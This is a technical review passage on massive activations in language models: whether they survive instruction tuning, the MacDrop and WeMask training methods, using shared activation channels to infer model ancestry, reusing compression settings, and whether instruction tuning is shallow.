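GPT-2 kept the same top three outlier channels. BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token, gained dozens of new outlier channels. The table overstates this growth because its last column counts every channel that qualified in even one of the 20 copies. Still, the outliers varied between copies in some models. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, no channel qualified in more than 70% of the copies.

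Even in GPT-2, the values of the persistent channels changed. The variance of the strongest outlier channel rose from 619 to 3,512 on average, while the mean values of the outlier channels fell. Rudman and colleagues could then classify sentences with 79.66% accuracy by applying a single threshold to the strongest channel, compared with 81.90% for the full model.

A channel that distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones can't be acting as a constant, so the GPT-2 result shows that fine-tuning can keep an outlier in the same channel while giving it a new function. But it provides little evidence about whether massive activations survive. The base–chat comparisons are much better evidence for that.

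### Why the channels survive

Massive activations persist through instruction tuning, possibly because tuning changes the weights too little to move them, or because moving them would damage the model so much that training leaves them in place.

The first explanation is plausible because a massive activation depends on only a few weights. In a gated block, its size is roughly proportional to the product of a gate weight, an up weight and a down weight. If the block's input stayed the same, making all three weights 1% larger would increase the activation by about 3%, and halving the activation would require shrinking each weight by about 21%.

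Adam also tends to change large weights by a smaller percentage than small ones, because its steps don't depend on the size of the weight. With a learning rate of 0.00002, which *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* uses for instruction tuning, 1,000 steps in the same direction move a weight by about 0.02. That would double a weight of 0.02 but change a weight of 1 by 2%.

The zeroing experiments support the second explanation, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct breaks down without its massive weights. But they show only that removing the activations harms the model, not that changing their size does. RMSNorm divides out most of the size, which is why the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B can be a sink token with much smaller activations than the first token. Size still matters somewhat because a late block has to cancel the values, but the model could probably function after a moderate change.

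The Gemma-2 models allow a rough test of the second explanation. Oh and colleagues found that zeroing massive weights in these models causes almost no loss of accuracy, and that even removing all of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ in that layer makes no noticeable difference. If massive weights persisted mainly because changing them hurts accuracy, tuning should have been free to rearrange them in Gemma-2. Yet all three Gemma-2 pairs share at least four of their five largest entries, so small weight updates seem to be enough to explain the persistence.

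Small updates may not be necessary, however. Sun and colleagues noticed that Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have massive activations in channel 2070, and inferred that Mixtral may have started from Mistral's weights. The lists from Oh and colleagues support this, because entry 7310 in layer 2 is the largest in both models. But Mixtral's massive activations are about ten times as large. If Mixtral started from Mistral, its training kept the channel and source row but greatly increased the size of the activations.

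The channel of a massive activation may be harder to change than its size. Training can enlarge or shrink the activation gradually, but moving it to another channel would mean building up a new large value while later blocks still rely on the old one.

None of these comparisons measures how far the weights in the spike layer moved during tuning. Anyone with a matched pair of open models could measure this directly. They could also copy the base model's spike layer into the chat model and see how the massive activations change. If the activations stayed almost the same, tuning's changes to that layer would have little effect on them. Any remaining difference from the base model would have to come from earlier layers.

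### Making a model less dependent on massive weights

Ordinary instruction tuning leaves a model dependent on its massive weights, but Oh and colleagues developed a training procedure called MacDrop that can reduce this dependence. It works alongside *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter.

MacDrop takes the five rows of massive weights in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ and randomly sets some of their entries to zero at each training step. At step $t$ of $T$, the probability of dropping an entry is

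$$p_t = p_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

With $p_0 = 0.8$, MacDrop drops about 80% of the entries at the start of training, 40% halfway through and none at the end. It restores the original values after each step, so the finished model contains all its pretrained massive weights, plus an adapter that learned to work when many of them were missing.

Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in this way for 579 steps on a set of instructions and answers. They also tried DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the length and direction of the weights separately. To test how much the models depended on their massive weights, they then set the three most important rows of these weights to zero. The table gives mean accuracy on five tasks afterward.

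| Model and adapter | Ordinary tuning | With MacDrop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 40.4% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, DoRA | 40.3% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-7B, DoRA | 56.4% | 73.3% |

With the rows intact, Llama-3-8B scored 76.1% after ordinary DoRA tuning and 76.4% with MacDrop, so MacDrop hardly changed the model's normal accuracy. It also prevented most of the collapse, but this benefit was much smaller with LoRA, especially for Llama-3-8B.

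This result may mean that the model learned to work without massive activations, or that the adapter learned to produce them when the original rows are missing. The second is possible because the adapter also covers the feed-forward block where these activations originate. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but measuring the hidden states after zeroing the rows would.

When the dropout probability stayed at 0.85 or above throughout training, accuracy fell below that of ordinary LoRA, presumably because the adapter never adjusted to the complete weights. MacDrop also brought no benefit in Phi-3-medium and the Gemma-2 models, which depend little on massive weights.

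### Changing what attention receives

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* changes the first token's input to attention without changing the massive weights. Its method, WeMask, zeroes the channels with the largest RMSNorm gains in that input, in the layers after the one where the massive activations emerge. The aim is to make the sink token's state less rigid, so that attention can respond more to the text.

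The paper tested WeMask on Qwen3-4B, both as an addition to a model that had already been tuned and as part of the tuning itself. Ordinary tuning gave a mean accuracy of 64.43% on five sets of questions. These are the results with different shares of the channels masked:

| Channels masked | Mask added after tuning | Mask present during tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.91% | 64.92% |
| 30% | 64.88% | 64.73% |
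| 50% | 64.74% | 64.76% |
| 70% | 64.63% | 64.88% |
| 100% | 37.89% | 62.24% |

Masking some of the channels raised accuracy by half a point at most. In the last row, every channel is masked, so attention receives nothing from the first token's hidden state. Adding this mask to a finished model reduced its accuracy almost to the 34% expected from guessing, but a model tuned with the mask in place lost only about two points.

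Tuning can therefore teach a model to work largely without the sink token's usual state, assuming the mask also stayed in place during the test. If the key and value projections have no bias terms, a zero input gives the first token a key and a value of zero. Attention can still use this token as a sink, though less easily than one with a learned key.

The results for mathematics are harder to reconcile with this. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 20.26% after ordinary tuning. The test limited answers to 128 tokens, which may explain the low score. Adding the full mask after tuning didn't cause a collapse (the score was 20.89%), but including it during tuning reduced the score to 14.59%. The effect of the mask evidently depends on the task and the tuning data, and the paper doesn't explain why the pattern reversed.

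The choice of channels also matters, since masking those with the largest activations, or random ones, clearly made the model worse. WeMask weakened the attention sink without eliminating it, and the paper argues that a moderate reduction is better than complete removal.

The same paper used WeMask with DPO and GRPO, two methods that often follow instruction tuning. With DPO, the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, rose from 72.30% to 74.74%. With GRPO, the score rose from 7.40% to 7.80% on a set of competition problems and fell from 43.67% to 43.33% on another set of mathematics problems. Both GRPO changes are smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

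These experiments measure how well the models perform, not how large their massive activations are before and after DPO or GRPO. The unchanged super experts in Qwen's reasoning model are more direct evidence of how later training affects the activations.

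## What similar activation profiles do and do not show

When a base model and its chat version have matching activation profiles, their massive activations appear in the same few channels, tokens and layers. Most conclusions about where massive activations come from, which models are related, how to compress a chat model or how deeply instruction tuning changes a model need more evidence than this match.

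### Do massive activations come from pretraining?

The base checkpoint has massive activations before instruction tuning begins, and the chat checkpoint has them in the same channels, produced by the same weights. Developers start tuning from the base weights, so the simplest explanation is that the chat model inherited its massive activations from the base model.

Comparing only Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 would not show whether their three shared super experts came from pretraining, because a tuning stage common to both models could have created them. Su and colleagues ruled out that explanation by finding the same three experts in the base version.

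A model labeled "base" may already have learned from instructions, because some developers add them to the last part of pretraining. Pythia provides clearer evidence because its checkpoints go back to the start of training. In Pythia-410M, the three largest channels were in place less than 3% of the way through training.

Tuning might also disturb a massive activation and then restore it. McClendon and colleagues zeroed the weights that write to the largest channel in their 51-million-parameter model and resumed pretraining for a few hundred steps, and the activation grew back. Finding the same massive activation before and after tuning therefore doesn't prove that tuning didn't change its weights. But the channel would still come from pretraining, because tuning would only be rebuilding what was there before.

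The inference is sound for the channels and source weights of the models that researchers have compared, but not for every detail of the profile. In the tuned version of Mixtral, newlines lost their massive activations.

### Do they come from the architecture?

An and colleagues infer from the persistence of outliers that they are rooted in the transformer architecture. But a chat model would inherit outliers from its base model whatever their cause, so their persistence can't show that the architecture is responsible.

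Training new models is more informative. When McClendon and colleagues changed only the random seed, massive activations developed again, but in different channels. The architecture and training method may therefore explain why a model has massive activations, but not which channels they appear in. LLaMA2-7B and its chat version both have them in channel 1415 because they share weights.

Vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens, provide a more direct test because researchers have trained very similar architectures for different tasks. Sun and colleagues examined three that each have 24 layers, 1,024 channels and 16 attention heads. The CLIP and DINOv2 models have massive activations, but the MAE model doesn't. In the MAE model, channel 927 is large at every token, so it is an outlier feature rather than a massive activation. The models differ in a few details, such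 as patch size, but the comparison suggests that a transformer's architecture doesn't guarantee massive activations.

Changing the architecture can prevent them, however, and An and colleagues' own experiments are much better support for their conclusion than the comparison with tuned models. They trained five versions of GPT-2 with different attention. Let $o$ be the ordinary output of an attention head, $v'$ a learned vector, and $p'$ a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. The versions can then be written as follows:

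| Version | Output of the head | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $o$ | Yes |
| Fixed bias | $o + v'$ | Yes |
| Bias that depends on the token | $o + p'v'$ | Yes |
| Extra learned key and value | $(1-p')\,o + p'v'$ | No |
| Learned scaling factor $S$ | $S\,o$ | No |

The third and fourth versions differ only in the factor $1-p'$, which lets a head reduce its ordinary output. Adding a bias alone did not prevent outliers, but letting the head scale down its output did. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that an extra key works even when its value is zero.

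Work by Elhage and colleagues and by Park and colleagues suggests that the optimiser also matters, because Adam helps to concentrate large values in single channels. It would therefore be more accurate to say that massive activations arise from architecture and training together. An and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments support the role of architecture, at least in a small model.

### Do two models share an ancestor?

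Sun and colleagues' suggestion that Mixtral-8x7B descends from Mistral-7B rests on a single shared channel, 2070.

Both models have 4,096 channels. If every channel were equally likely, the probability that two unrelated models with one massive channel each would match is 1 in 4,096. With two massive channels each, the number of possible pairs is

$$\binom{4096}{2} = \frac{4096 \times 4095}{2} = 8{,}386{,}560$$

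so the probability that both channels match is 1 in 8,386,560.

The second figure doesn't apply to Mixtral. Sun and colleagues list two channels for it, 2070 and 3398, but report only 2070 as shared with Mistral-7B. The chance that one channel from Mistral-7B matches either of Mixtral's two is 1 in 2,048.

They examined many models and could have noticed a match between any two, which makes a coincidental match more likely. Six of their base models have 4,096 channels, which gives 15 pairs. If each model had two massive channels, the chance that at least one pair shared a channel would be about 1.5%. That isn't negligible, but the match they found was between two models from the same company, which were already plausibly related.

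Entry 7310 of the intermediate state is also the largest in both models. This is independent evidence, because the order of the 14,336 entries is unrelated to the order of the channels. For unrelated models, the chance of both matches is therefore about 1 in 29 million ($2{,}048 \times 14{,}336$).

LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, is an example of a complete match between models with a known shared history. Its developers built it on a tuned version of LLaMA2-7B. Su and colleagues found super weights in its second layer at rows 1415 and 2533, both in column 7890. Those rows are the two massive channels of LLaMA2-7B, and the column corresponds to the largest entry of LLaMA2-7B's intermediate state. With 11,008 possible columns, the chance that an unrelated model would match both rows and the column is about 1 in 92 billion.

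### What could produce a false match

These calculations assume that every channel is equally likely. If channel $c$ has probability $p_c$ of becoming a model's largest, the chance that two independent runs choose the same one is

$$\sum_{c=1}^{d} p_c^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{d}$$

The lowest possible value is 1 in 4,096, which occurs only when all channels are equally likely. If only 100 channels could become massive, this minimum would rise to 1 in 100.

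In theory, every channel should be equally likely to develop massive activations, because shuffling a model's channels doesn't affect how it trains. McClendon and colleagues' two small models both had channel 399 in their top three, but they were only one of four pairs with different seeds. If all channels were equally likely, the chance of at least one such match in the four pairs would be about 4%, so the result is only weak evidence that some channels are favoured.

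Treating any overlap among the top three channels as proof of common ancestry would have wrongly linked two separate training runs. Comparing only the largest channel would have avoided this mistake, because that channel differed in all four pairs.

The same company developed Mistral-7B and Mixtral, and it may have initialized both with the same code and seed. If so, the models could have started from some of the same random numbers and therefore developed the same massive channel, even if Mixtral never used Mistral-7B's trained weights. Nobody seems to have reported how often this happens. Training two models from the same initial weights on different data would show whether they tend to develop the same massive channel.

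The strength of the conclusion also depends on how plausible a relationship was beforehand. Suppose someone gave it a 10% chance and expected a descendant to keep the channel. A match with a 1-in-2,048 chance of coincidence would raise that probability to 99.6%. If only 100 channels were possible, the chance of coincidence would be 1 in 50, and the match would raise the probability to about 85%. Including the match at entry 7310 makes the case strong under either assumption, unless the models shared their initial weights.

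The match doesn't show which model came first, however. Mixtral could have started from Mistral-7B, or both could have started from an unpublished model.

### What could hide a real match

Two related models can also have massive activations in different channels. Anyone with a model's weights can reorder its channels without changing its answers, so channel 2070 might become channel 15. Reordering doesn't change the sizes of the massive activations, so comparing the sizes could still reveal the relationship.

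A rotation can remove even that evidence by spreading large values over many channels. Developers may do this for ordinary reasons, since compression methods such as QuaRot rotate a model to remove outliers. A model trained from scratch to imitate another model's answers would also have its own massive channels. A missing match is therefore poor evidence that two models are unrelated.

Researchers have developed more reliable tests of ancestry, known as *model fingerprinting*. HuRef, which Boyi Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares products of matrices that don't depend on the order of the channels. One example is

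$$E\,W_Q W_K^\top E^\top$$

where each row of $E$ is a token's embedding, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn such rows into queries and keys. Reordering the channels with a permutation matrix $P$ replaces $E$ with $EP$, $W_Q$ with $P^\top W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $P^\top W_K$. Since $PP^\top$ is the identity matrix, the product stays the same.

In 2025, Sally Zhu and colleagues used the same symmetry to calculate the probability that two models would resemble each other by chance. They shuffled the internal units of one model to make copies that training could equally well have produced. If the original resembles a second model much more closely than the copies do, the two models probably share an origin. They tested all 210 pairs from 21 open models and identified every related pair.

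Neither method relies on massive activations, and no comparable test of massive activations as a fingerprint appears to exist. The evidence so far comes from a few small comparisons. In all ten of Oh and colleagues' pairs of base and tuned models, both models had the same largest intermediate entry, while the largest channel differed between the models in all four pairs with different seeds. These results are encouraging, but fourteen pairs are too few to estimate an error rate. Massive activations are best used as a quick first check before a proper fingerprinting method.

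### Can a chat model use its base model's compression settings?

Compressing a model involves decisions such as which weights to store at high precision, what range of values to allow and how much accuracy to give up. If the base and chat models have the same activation profile, an engineer might make these decisions once and use them for both.

The list of weights to protect is the most likely to carry over from a base model to its tuned version. Su and colleagues found the same super experts in base and tuned models. For each model they tested, the list also stayed the same across several kinds of text, including English, Chinese, mathematics and code. A list made using ordinary web text would therefore probably be right for a chat model.

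This doesn't apply to every outlier. Some experts in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B also produce very large values, but which experts do so depends on the text. Removing three of them raised perplexity by only 0.01, whereas removing the three super experts raised it nearly sevenfold.

Ranges are less certain because they depend on the size of the activations, which a list of locations doesn't include. Suppose an engineer sets the upper limit at 2,622, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B, and both massive activations are 10% larger in the chat model. The limit would cut the largest from 2,884 to 2,622. After RMSNorm, the two massive channels would be off by only about 3% and 7%.

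A change of location could be much worse. Some methods store a list of sink tokens precisely and use a narrow range for all other tokens. If the range ended at 20 and the chat model had a massive activation of 802 at a token that wasn't on the list, the value would be cut to 20. Listing a token unnecessarily is less harmful. A list made for the base version of Mixtral might include newlines, which no longer carry massive activations in the tuned version, but storing them precisely would only waste some memory. The same reasoning applies to methods that save memory by discarding the stored keys and values of old tokens, since they must keep those of the sink tokens.

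How much compression a model can tolerate is the hardest setting to carry over. Qwen3-30B-A3B can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, with the same weights in both modes. Su and colleagues removed its three super experts and tested both:

| Test | Mode | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | Direct | 79.33% | 72.52% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Direct | 89.61% | 42.38% |
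| MATH-500, harder mathematics | Reasoning | 88.00% | 1.40% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | Reasoning | 80.00% | 0.00% |

The weights are identical in every row, yet the losses range from about 7 percentage points to complete failure. Even a perfect match between two activation profiles wouldn't guarantee that compression does the same damage in different uses. Removing whole experts is an extreme intervention, but an engineer who tests a base model only on short questions could easily miss a problem that appears when the chat model writes long answers.

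An and colleagues show that outliers affect compression. Storing the weights of standard GPT-2 in 8 bits raised its perplexity from 27.24 to 93.44. In a version with a learned scaling factor, which has no outliers of this kind, perplexity rose only from 26.95 to 29.22. Removing the smaller half of the weights raised perplexity to 7,235.68 in the standard model and 39.47 in the modified one. Models with similar outliers will therefore probably have similar difficulties, but this experiment compared two architectures, not a base model and its chat version.

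Neither group tested a base model's settings on its chat version. A direct test would compress the chat model twice, once with the base model's settings and once with its own, and compare the results on both long and short answers. Until someone does this for a particular model and method, it makes sense to reuse the list of protected weights after a quick check, but to measure the ranges and the accuracy loss again.

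### Is instruction tuning shallow?

Massive activations are among the largest values in a model, and some models collapse without them. If instruction tuning hardly changes them, one might conclude that it changes the model only superficially.

A value can be essential without containing much information. If a chat model begins every input with a BOS token, the hidden state at that token is the same whether the user asks for a recipe or for help with a dangerous experiment. The massive activations there can't show how the model responds to either request, and comparing them with the base model's can't show whether that response has changed. Values at other sink tokens vary slightly between texts, but replacing them with their averages hardly affects LLaMA2-7B.

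Su and colleagues suggest that the weights behind massive activations may have a more specific role. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the output of Llama-3.2-1B's spike layer into features. The ten features most closely connected with the super weights responded strongly to the end-of-text token. Models without these weights repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Su and colleagues infer that super experts, the equivalent of super weights in mixture-of-experts models, help determine when a model stops generating text.

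If so, the source of massive activations would affect a behavior that instruction tuning clearly changes, since a chat model has to end its answers. But the evidence has other explanations. The end-of-text token may be an attention sink, in which case features connected with the super weights would respond to it anyway. Endless repetition could also be a general sign of a broken model.

A constant can contain information about how developers trained a model even if it contains none about the current input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows this with 33 models tuned for narrow purposes, such as giving risky financial advice. When the average difference between the tuned and original models' activations at the first few tokens is added to the tuned model's hidden states as it writes, its answers resemble the tuning data.

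A GPT-5 agent with access to these differences identified the general purpose of the tuning in 91% of the models. Without them, it succeeded in only 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts. The tuned models' predictions on the tuning data also became worse when the researchers replaced the part of the hidden state that differed with the original model's.

Early tokens can show changes that comparing massive activations would miss. A model could keep nearly the same value in channel 1415 while hundreds of other channels shifted slightly in a consistent direction.

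But the same method detected few traces, if any, of broad tuning like that used for chat models. This tuning turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, so a model can change a lot without showing a clear trace. A plausible explanation is that chat data covers many topics and doesn't push every hidden state in the same direction.

Earlier studies that the paper cites offer better arguments for calling instruction tuning shallow. They found that tuned models stay close to their original weights and that tuning mostly affects the later layers. These findings concern the whole network, but a small change in the weights can still have large effects. When Yu and colleagues changed a single weight in LLaMA-7B, the model's accuracy fell by half.

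Instruction tuning could be called "shallow" because the weights change little, because only late layers change, or because the model learns a new style but no new abilities. Massive activations can stay stable whether or not any of these is true. To find out how much a model's behaviour has changed, researchers have to test that behaviour, or at least compare the parts of its hidden states that vary with the input. Wolfram and Schein made this comparison of hidden states with Gemma-2-9B and found clear differences in the later layers when they used prompts with instructions.
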